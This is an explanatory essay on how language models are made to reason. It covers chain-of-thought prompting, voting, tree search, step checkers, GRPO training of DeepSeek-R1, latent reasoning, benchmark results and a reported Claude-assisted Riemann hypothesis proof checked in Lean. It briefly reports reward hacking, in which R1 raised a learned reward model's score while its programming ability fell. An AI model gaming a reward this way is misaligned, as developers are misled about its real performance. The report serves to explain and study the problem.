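In a 2019 lecture at NeurIPS, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called for the field to move from System 1 to System 2. He and Anirudh Goyal developed the programme in a 2020 paper, *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*. They were concerned that neural networks do badly when conditions differ from those in training. They wanted networks to store knowledge in separate pieces that can be recombined, to represent cause and effect, and to reason with a few high-level concepts at a time, of the kind people can put into words.

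When a French driver rents a car in Britain, almost everything she knows about driving still applies, except that she must drive on the left. If her knowledge is in separate pieces, she can replace that one rule, keep the rest, and think carefully at the first few roundabouts. A network that has blended the rule into everything else it learned about roads might need a lot of new practice.

Goyal and Bengio thus want knowledge organised in a particular way, while the cup example requires only more steps. A model could reason at length and still misapply an old rule in a new country. Better reasoning on long problems is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle new ones, so researchers have to test the two abilities separately.

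### Are there really two systems?

Both arguments borrow their vocabulary from psychology, where the division between System 1 and System 2 is disputed. *Clarifying System 1 & 2 through the Common Model of Cognition* (2023) reports that researchers usually describe System 2 as slow, effortful, rational, reliant on working memory and able to work with explicit statements. In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), the psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued that such properties do not reliably occur together. A mental process can be conscious or not, intentional or not, efficient or not, and controllable or not, which allows sixteen combinations. A two-system theory requires most thinking to fall into just two of them. An experienced typist means to write each word but spends almost no effort on finding the keys, so her typing is intentional like System 2 and efficient like System 1.

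This criticism does not affect the result about the cups, which depends on counting layers and not on the theory that people have two systems. It does undermine a common inference from people to machines. If the properties of System 2 do not always occur together in people, then a model that spends a long time on a problem is not necessarily rational, or good at noticing when its first answer was wrong.

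The boundary also moves with training. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta trained a language model to give immediately the answers it had previously reached through intermediate steps. They first ran the model with a slow method on many questions without known answers. They kept the results on which repeated runs agreed, threw away the intermediate text, and trained the model on the questions and final answers alone. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024) summarises the outcome as lower running costs and better performance. The training worked for several slow methods, including one in which the model rewords a question before answering it, but not for step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems.

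Distillation therefore changes what a model can do in a single pass but doesn't remove the limit. He and his colleagues point out that a distilled model still answers in one pass, so the same theorems apply to it. With the right training, a model could presumably learn to track the cups through a hundred swaps in one pass, but it would still fail at some larger number.

The claim that general intelligence requires System 2 holds in a limited form. Assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a system that must solve problems of any length needs to be able to do more sequential computation when a problem requires it. It can do this by writing out its reasoning or by running the same layers repeatedly before answering. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper shows that log n repetitions are enough for the cups. A separate program can also do the extra computation, as in Lee's experiment, and so can an agent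 that acts, looks at the result and runs its network again, as long as it keeps a record of its progress. None of these methods needs a distinct module for slow thought or anything like human effort. For unfamiliar problems, the case for deliberation rests on plausibility and experiment, since no comparable theorem shows that learning quickly requires deliberation.

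## How language models are made to reason step by step

Writing out intermediate steps gives a model more sequential computation, but this helps only if the steps are right. A language model can continue a calculation with a plausible mistake as easily as with the correct next line, and everything after the mistake builds on it. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers developed several methods for getting language models to reason reliably, which differ mainly in how they separate good attempts from bad ones.

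### Worked examples in the prompt

The simplest method changes only the prompt, the text a user gives the model, and not the model's weights. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight mathematics questions into the prompt, each followed by a few sentences of working and then the answer. They ended the prompt with the question they wanted answered. Language models tend to continue patterns, so the model wrote out its own working before it answered.

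In one test question, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. When the examples in the prompt showed only answers, the model answered 27. When they also showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. It made little difference on single-step problems, and it helped only models with roughly 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered immediately.

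Wei and colleagues also tested why the working helps. In one version, the model wrote a row of dots about as long as the equation it needed, which gave it extra tokens without any content. In another, it gave its answer first and its working afterwards. In both versions, the model did about as well as it did with no working, so the benefit seems to come from what the steps contain and from having them before the answer.

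This method has no way of catching errors. The researchers read 50 wrong solutions by LaMDA, another Google model, and found that 46% were almost correct, with a slip in arithmetic or one missing step. The other 54% had serious errors in understanding or coherence. Only two of 50 solutions with correct answers used faulty reasoning, which suggests that on these problems the final answer is a fairly good guide to the quality of the reasoning.

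### Sampling and voting

A model that makes occasional mistakes will probably not make the same one in every attempt at a question. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used the same worked examples but had the model pick each token partly at random, so its working differed each time. They generated 40 solutions to each question and took the most common final answer. PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

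The arithmetic of voting shows when this should work. Suppose a question has a yes or no answer, and each of five attempts has an independent probability p of being right. The majority is right if at least three attempts are, which has probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If each of five independent votes is right with probability p = 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or about 68%. At p = 0.4, the probability is about 32%. Voting therefore raises the accuracy of a model that is usually right and lowers the accuracy of one that is usually wrong. More votes strengthen both effects, and with 41 votes the figures are about 90% and 10%.

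Picking the most common answer tolerates more wrong attempts when a question has many possible answers, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If 40% of the attempts arrive at 18 and the others are spread over twenty different numbers, 18 is easily the most common answer.

But real attempts are not independent. One of the tests asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have either flipped it or left it alone. LaMDA got 72.4% of these questions right with a single solution and 73.5% by voting. If each attempt at each question had an independent 72% chance of success, a vote among 40 attempts would have been right more than 99% of the time. Presumably the model was consistently right about most of the questions and consistently wrong about the rest, and voting can't correct a consistent mistake.

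Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to solutions to which the model assigned higher probabilities. After they adjusted for length, accuracy was almost the same as with a simple vote (74.1% against 74.4% on GSM8K), because the model assigned similar probabilities to its correct and incorrect solutions. Voting also works only when a program can check whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and multiple-choice questions but not for essays or proofs.

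### Searching through partial solutions

When a model attempts a problem many times, a perfect checker can identify a correct answer that appears too rarely to win a vote. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. For some problems a perfect checker exists, and the difficulty is producing an answer that passes.

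In the Game of 24, for example, a player must combine four numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games and found that about 60% of its written solutions had already failed after the first three words, such as "4 + 9". No continuation could then reach 24, but the model kept generating because ordinary text generation never goes back to change earlier words.

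Yao and colleagues therefore wrapped the model in a search program. The program gives GPT-4 the four numbers and prompts it for several possible first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then prompts GPT-4 to rate each resulting position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", repeats the rating three times to reduce noise, and keeps the five best positions. It prompts for second steps from each of these, then rates and prunes again. One second step is 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and the third step is then 4 × 6 = 24.

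| Method, all using GPT-4 | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 7.3% |
| One written solution | 4% |
| Vote over 100 written solutions | 9% |
| 100 written solutions and a perfect checker | 49% |
| Search, keeping one position at each step | 45% |
| Search, keeping five positions at each step | 74% |

The attempts were again far from independent. If each of 100 tries had an independent 4% chance of success, GPT-4 would have solved 98% of the games rather than 49%. It must have had almost no chance in many of them, so generating additional complete solutions would have helped little. Search did better because it abandoned bad openings early and concentrated on positions that could still reach 24.

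Yao and colleagues took the idea from work on problem solving that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw began in the 1950s, and presented it as a way to add System 2 to a model whose token-by-token choices resemble System 1. But people had to supply much of the deliberation by deciding what counted as a step in each task, writing prompts for proposing and rating steps, and choosing a search procedure. For crosswords, the researchers used a different procedure, which follows the most promising entry until the puzzle looks impossible and then backs up. The model also rates its own steps. The ratings only have to be roughly right, but on a harder problem the model may rate a hopeless position as highly as a good one.

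### Training a separate checker

Developers can train another network to judge the model's solutions instead of relying on the model's own ratings. This network is called a reward model because its score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) compared two kinds of reward model: outcome checkers, which learn from whether each solution reached the right answer, and step checkers, which learn from people's judgements of every line.

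People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition-style problems, marking each step as positive, negative or neutral. This labelling was expensive, so the researchers mostly chose solutions that the current checker rated highly even though they reached a wrong answer. The checker had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these. In a smaller experiment, choosing examples in a similar way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as choosing at random.

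The step checker estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these estimates to score the whole solution. One low estimate is therefore enough to give the solution a low score. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, but if one of them falls to 0.1, the score drops to 0.08.

Lightman and colleagues then had a version of GPT-4 generate up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and used the step checker to pick one solution per problem. Its picks were right for 78.2% of the problems. The step checker was more accurate than both voting and the outcome checker, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates for each, it was right on 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome checker and 61.3% for voting.

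In the main experiment the checkers learned from different sets of solutions, so the comparison was somewhat unfair. A second experiment used smaller models and identical solutions, with the large step checker replacing human labellers, and judging steps still worked better. One reason is that an outcome checker learns to approve any solution with the right answer, even if the reasoning is bad.

The checker only chose among the solutions and did not make the model that wrote them any better at writing them. Generating 1,860 solutions to get one answer also takes far too much computation for ordinary use. Lightman and colleagues described training the model that wrote the solutions as a natural next step, but deliberately left it out.

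### Reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check

OpenAI announced o1, a model trained in this way, on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) said that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, but did not publish the algorithm. The company reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and would have placed among the top 500 American students in the AIME, a qualifying exam for the country's mathematical olympiad. It did less well on Chollet's visual puzzles, where ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* called its scores "modest". The same report said the model was designed to use step-by-step reasoning both in training and when answering.

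The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained R1 and another model, R1-Zero. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights. DeepSeek trained R1 on examples as well as through reinforcement learning.

In each round of R1-Zero's training, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and a program gave each answer a reward. For a mathematics problem, the program compared the final result with the known one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it ran the code on a set of tests. The model received a second, equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. The reward did not depend on what the reasoning contained. DeepSeek left out mathematical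 proofs because they are hard for a program to check.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same question. The "advantage" of answer i, which had reward rᵢ, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward in the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Training changes the weights to make the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If only one answer had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect.

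If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from comparing them. The model must therefore already succeed occasionally. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem would succeed at least once in 16 attempts less than 2% of the time. This may partly explain why DeepSeek's early experiments with much smaller models made no real progress on the AIME. Those models also began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer.

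The update itself includes two brakes. Let ρᵢ be the probability of answer i under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The algorithm maximises the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD,

where clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) means ρᵢ held within those limits. If ε is 0.2, a right answer with an advantage of 1.73 contributes at most 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08, and making it more than 20% likelier brings no further gain. This discourages the algorithm from changing the model drastically on the basis of a few answers. (DeepSeek used a far looser limit for R1, with ε set to 10.) D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets how much that counts. DeepSeek set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 rounds, which allowed the model to move a long way over the whole of training.

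An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network of similar size to predict, partway through an answer, how much reward the answer will get. This is hard when the model may correct itself later. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need the second network. But it gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so if a right answer includes a pointless detour or two errors that cancel out, training makes those more likely too.

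### What changed in training

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 rounds of training. Voting among several of its answers raised the score to 86.7%. On the hardest problems in another mathematics test, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% during training.

The model's answers also grew steadily longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. Longer reasoning was more often correct, so training made it more common. Words associated with checking, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was almost absent at the start, appeared occasionally between rounds 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after round 8,000. Length rose sharply at round 8,200 because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and accuracy jumped at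 the same time.

The model's pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. It had therefore probably seen many examples of people and machines checking their work, and may not have invented self-correction on its own. To test whether such examples were necessary, DeepSeek applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematical model released before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version trained to follow instructions. This improvement could not have depended on text copied from o1, but it could still have depended on human examples of checking.

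R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of tidier examples of reasoning, which people and another model had rewritten in a conversational style. It then used reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct solutions from the resulting model and added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. It trained the base model on this combined set, then did a final round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, only slightly better than R1-Zero, but was far better at following instructions and at general conversation.

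The *DeepSeek-R1* paper warns that R1's use of the first person in its reasoning reflects its developers' choices and is not a sign of human-like intelligence. The paper puts the cost of all this training at $294,000, excluding pretraining of the base model and assuming each chip rents for $2 per hour.

Smaller models learned more from R1's solutions than from trial and error. A model with 32 billion weights scored 47% on the AIME after more than 10,000 rounds of reinforcement learning. The same base model scored 72.6% after training on 800,000 examples from the R1 project. Reinforcement learning is thus mainly needed to find good reasoning, and once one model has found it, others can copy it with less computation.

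DeepSeek also tried the more elaborate methods and gave them up. Step checkers were useful for choosing among finished answers, but they were harder to use in reinforcement learning. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, and a model trained against a learned checker finds ways to exploit it. Monte Carlo tree search works well for Go, but a text has an enormous number of possible continuations, and limiting how many the search could consider left it stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek said that these failures don't prove that the methods can't work. Still, R1-Zero learned to try alternatives and revisit its mistakes within a single stretch of text, without a programmed search.

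The biggest weakness of this approach is that it needs a reliable reward. When DeepSeek used a learned reward model to make R1 more helpful, the reward kept rising while R1's performance at competitive programming fell. R1 was learning to get high scores from the reward model without giving better answers, a problem called reward hacking. DeepSeek limited the damage by using such rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 rounds. It considers reinforcement learning an open problem for tasks like writing, which have no dependable reward. Success in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how quickly deliberate reasoning will improve in other areas.

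### Computing more in training or more when answering

All these methods use test-time compute, the computation a model does while answering. In August 2024, a month before o1 appeared, Charlie Snell and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind compared adding test-time compute with using a larger model in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They found that a small model given extra computation for each question could outperform one 14 times its size, but only on problems where the small model already had some success. For the hardest problems, using the computation for pretraining worked better.

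The best choice also depends on how many questions people will ask. Suppose a better model costs an extra $10 million to train, while getting the same improvement from longer reasoning costs 10 cents per question. Longer reasoning is cheaper up to 100 million questions, and training is cheaper beyond that. (This ignores the fact that larger models also cost more to run.)

Snell's comparison is now mostly of historical interest because it predates the training of models to reason at length. That training changes how much a model gains from extra computation. DeepSeek tested R1 and GPT-4o on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Voting among 16 GPT-4o solutions to each problem hardly improved its score, even though those solutions used more tokens in total than R1 did. On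 the AIME, 64 votes raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Separate attempts cannot build on each other, while a model reasoning in one long chain can return to an earlier step and correct it.

R1 also adjusts the length of its reasoning to the problem. It used fewer than 100 tokens to add one and one, fewer than 7,000 on easy competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest, though DeepSeek still saw it reason for too long about simple questions. Even with long chains of reasoning, making separate attempts helps. Voting among them raised R1's AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%. At least one of its 64 attempts was right for 90% of the problems, so a perfect checker choosing among them could have scored no higher than 90%.

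Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues tested reasoning models on tasks such as simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details. On some of these tasks, the models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. Extra computation helps most when the model can make progress with each step and no available tool, such as the short program in Lee's room-swapping test, can do the job with less computation.

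OpenAI expected later models to use far more computation per question. *o1* (2024), an online profile of the model, quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown saying on the day it was released that o1 thought for seconds, but that the company wanted later versions to think for hours, days or even weeks. He argued that people would gladly pay for that much computation if it produced a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

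### Reasoning without text

Text is a cumbersome way for a model to store intermediate results, because the network computes thousands of numbers at each position and the software then reduces them to a single token before the next round. Several groups have tried to keep the extra computation inside the network instead, an approach called latent reasoning.

Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced one such method, Coconut, in December 2024. At certain points, the model feeds the numbers from its last layer back in as its next input instead of picking a token. The researchers trained it on written reasoning, replacing the written steps with these internal ones a few at a time. Using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Coconut scored 97% on a logic test that requires searching through a network of connected facts, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. On the math test GSM8K, Coconut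 scored 34.1% and written reasoning 42.9%. Coconut may have done better on the logic test because a set of numbers can represent several routes through a puzzle at once, while a token commits the model to one.

The company Sapient Intelligence presented the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. It is not a language model, has only 27 million weights, and learns one type of puzzle, such as Sudoku, mazes or ARC, from around 1,000 examples and many altered copies of them. One of its two connected networks updates quickly and works on details, while the other updates slowly and guides the first. Its developers reported a score of about 40% on the first version of ARC, which is high for such a small system, and compared the design to the way the brain processes information at different speeds.

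ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM in August 2025 and measured 32% on puzzles it had kept private. It then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Replacing the two brain-inspired networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size changed the score by only about five percentage points. An outer loop in which the model repeatedly tries to improve its current answer mattered much more, with a single round of improvement adding 13 points over none. HRM also depended heavily on training with the sample solutions that accompany each test puzzle, so much of its score came from learning those particular puzzles rather than from a general ability to reason.

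In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified the design further with the Tiny Recursive Model, a single two-layer network with 7 million weights. The network keeps a current answer and a set of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this process up to 16 times. She reported scores of 45% on the first version of ARC and 8% on the harder second version. Her result supports ARC Prize's finding that repeatedly improving the answer matters most. Like HRM, however, the model has to learn each type of puzzle separately and cannot answer a question in English.

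In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a language model with 3.5 billion weights that can run a block of its layers many times before it produces each token. This is closer to what a general reasoner would need, because the model learns from ordinary text and can use more computation on harder questions. But it is about one two-hundredth the size of DeepSeek's base model.

There seems to be no public evidence that any of these designs had scaled to the level of the leading models by late 2026. Companies disclose little about their architectures, so one of them may be using latent reasoning privately. However, the strongest commercial models in Lee's tests still used thousands of reasoning tokens. Written reasoning has practical advantages that may explain why it has lasted. Pretraining supplies a vast number of written examples of reasoning, but nobody has a collection of good internal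 states for a model to imitate. People can also read written reasoning to find out where it went wrong, although Wei and colleagues cautioned that it only suggests how a model reached its answer and doesn't fully describe the computation behind it.

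## How well machines now reason, and what the tests leave in doubt

Reinforcement learning works best on problems whose answers a program can check, and the best-known tests of machine reasoning consist of such problems. Scores on these tests rose very quickly between 2025 and 2026.

### Puzzles with an unstated rule

Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to measure how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. A simple rule might turn any area enclosed by a green line yellow. The solver then gets a new first grid and must produce the second, including its size and the colour of every square. An attempt fails if any square is wrong, and the solver has two attempts. Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour.

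GPT-4o solved about 5% of the unpublished puzzles in the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3, which solved 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. By 2026 the best verified scores were around 98%, so this set no longer separates the leading models.

ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The format is the same, but the solver often has to combine several rules or work out when each one applies. For example, shapes with a hole might move left while solid shapes move right. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on about 400 people and kept the puzzles that at least two people solved within two attempts. The average participant solved about 60%.

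| Tested | Model | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | about 16% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |

ARC Prize verified all four scores on puzzles that it had not published, so the models could not simply have memorised the answers, but they may have had a lot of practice with the format. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colour for each digit in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, presumably because the model had seen many ARC puzzles in training.

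Chollet defines intelligence as skill gained relative to experience. By that definition, a person who solves 60% of the puzzles after a few minutes of practice may be more intelligent than a model that solves 92.5% after training on thousands of similar ones. The scores show that reasoning models can now work out quite complicated rules from a few examples, but not how much practice this took. ARC Prize has since moved on to ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games without instructions.

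### Research mathematics with a known answer

FrontierMath, a test run by the research institute Epoch AI, consists of original problems written by mathematicians. Each has a definite answer, such as a very large whole number, which a program can check and a model is unlikely to guess. Problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, could occupy a specialist for weeks. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It later solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

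These two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath, with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have been correct answers that the program marked wrong. But these errors can't explain most of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on all the Tier 4 problems would have meant only about 9% on the sound ones.

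There was also a conflict of interest, because OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and has access to many of the problems. Epoch withheld others, and when it tested GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, the model solved 10 of the 20 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had never seen and only 5 of the other 28. Access to the problems didn't seem to have inflated OpenAI's scores, at least at that point.

A correct number is weaker evidence of reasoning than a correct proof, because a model can sometimes find the number by spotting a pattern in small cases without being able to prove that the pattern continues.

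### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians can estimate how many primes there are below a number x by treating each number n as having a 1 in ln n chance of being prime. For x = 1,000,000 this gives about 78,627, and the true count is 78,498, so the estimate is about 130 too high. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis that implies that this error never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 in this case. He stated it in terms of the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum

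ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians can extend to complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He also claimed a proof of the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that he used an internal version of the model. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* summarises the note's timeline, which covers about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November.

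The proof builds on one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method bounds the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions. The method uses derivatives to show that a zero repeats, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative.

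In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he found a chain of transformations to substitute for repeated zeros, with one transformation for each zero, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. The transformations, called "theta lifts", turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested using about √X lifts, or about a thousand for X = 1,000,000.

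*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* is an illustrated guide to the code, and *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

- The chains of lifts show that certain weighted sums over the primes stay below roughly √x throughout long ranges of x, however far out one looks. This is the hard step.
- A zero with real part greater than ½ would eventually push such a sum above that limit, so no such zero exists.
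- The zeros are symmetrical about the line where the real part is ½. A zero at 0.4 would have a partner at 0.6, so there are none on the left either.

Alpöge supplied the analogy with Stepanov, tried it in a simplified setting, and steered the work towards a situation where the same trick might apply. Claude supplied much of the technical argument from there, and Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced me" near the end. He acknowledged that he wasn't an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them, which drew on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". This division of labour is as Alpöge described it, and he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The announcement came in the week of Anthropic's stock market flotation, and Mint (2026), citing the Associated Press, reported that he asked the company's chief executive whether he could announce the result at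 such a time. None of this affects whether the proof is correct, which others can check without relying on his word.

### How computers checked the proof

Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that the kernel is an older kind of program that applies rules literally, unlike a language model, so it wouldn't accept a step just because it looked plausible.

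A file that passes the kernel could still fail to prove the Riemann hypothesis if it defined the hypothesis wrongly, proved some other statement, assumed the result as an extra axiom, or exploited a bug in the checker. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explained how volunteers had ruled out each possibility.

The definition of the Riemann hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. It requires every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 to have real part ½, excluding the negative even integers and s = 1, where zeta has no ordinary value. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described this statement more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so Alpöge could not have adapted it to suit his proof. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement, and two independent tools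 confirmed that his code proves exactly that statement.

Sutherland (2026) recorded in *RH Lean proof* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also ran checkers written by other programmers, since independently written programs are unlikely to share a bug. One, nanoda, accepted the complete proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, took just over three minutes and comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Older versions of two checkers could not process the proof because they didn't support one of its constructions, but a newer version of con-leche then accepted it.

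Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as did Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. So Claude helped check its own proof, but the verdicts came from the checkers. The Lean and Mathlib communities say that dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half of one percent of the original length. Rubinstein found that six kernels accepted this version too. The original's length is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning the theorem requires.

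### What the proof still lacks

By early December, nobody had published a complete proof that a mathematician could read and follow. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen further statements that it does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but leaves out one essential bound. James Maynard, who won the Fields Medal for his work on primes, called it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI and pointed out that no human yet fully understands it.

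Some coverage also suggested that a written proof would be too long for anyone to read. Alpöge's note mentioned a version of more than 250,000 pages. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that he apologised on 23 November and said he had been joking.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the institute's rules require a proof to be published in a qualifying outlet, to be generally accepted by mathematicians, and to have been in print for at least two years, so the institute could hardly consider an award before the end of 2028. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". Mathematicians were also still examining a draft proof of about 900 pages that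 Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. According to thezvi, Masullo himself says the draft has many problems and is far from ready.

Few people expected a proof so soon. A week earlier, forecasters on Metaculus had predicted one around 2035. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, had suggested that people and AI together might manage it by 2050. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this result was more informative than earlier ones because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of dangerously capable AI. When an AI system solves some other famous problem, it may have tried hundreds and succeeded at one that happened to suit it. That is a good reply to the charge of cherry-picking, but it leaves open how well Claude would have done without a mathematician who had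 wanted to solve this problem since his student days.

### The dispute over larger puzzles

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple seemed to show that reasoning models fail on problems beyond a certain size. The researchers used four puzzles that they could make gradually harder, including the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

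On the smallest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models and used far fewer tokens. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. They did hardly any better when the prompt included a correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi.

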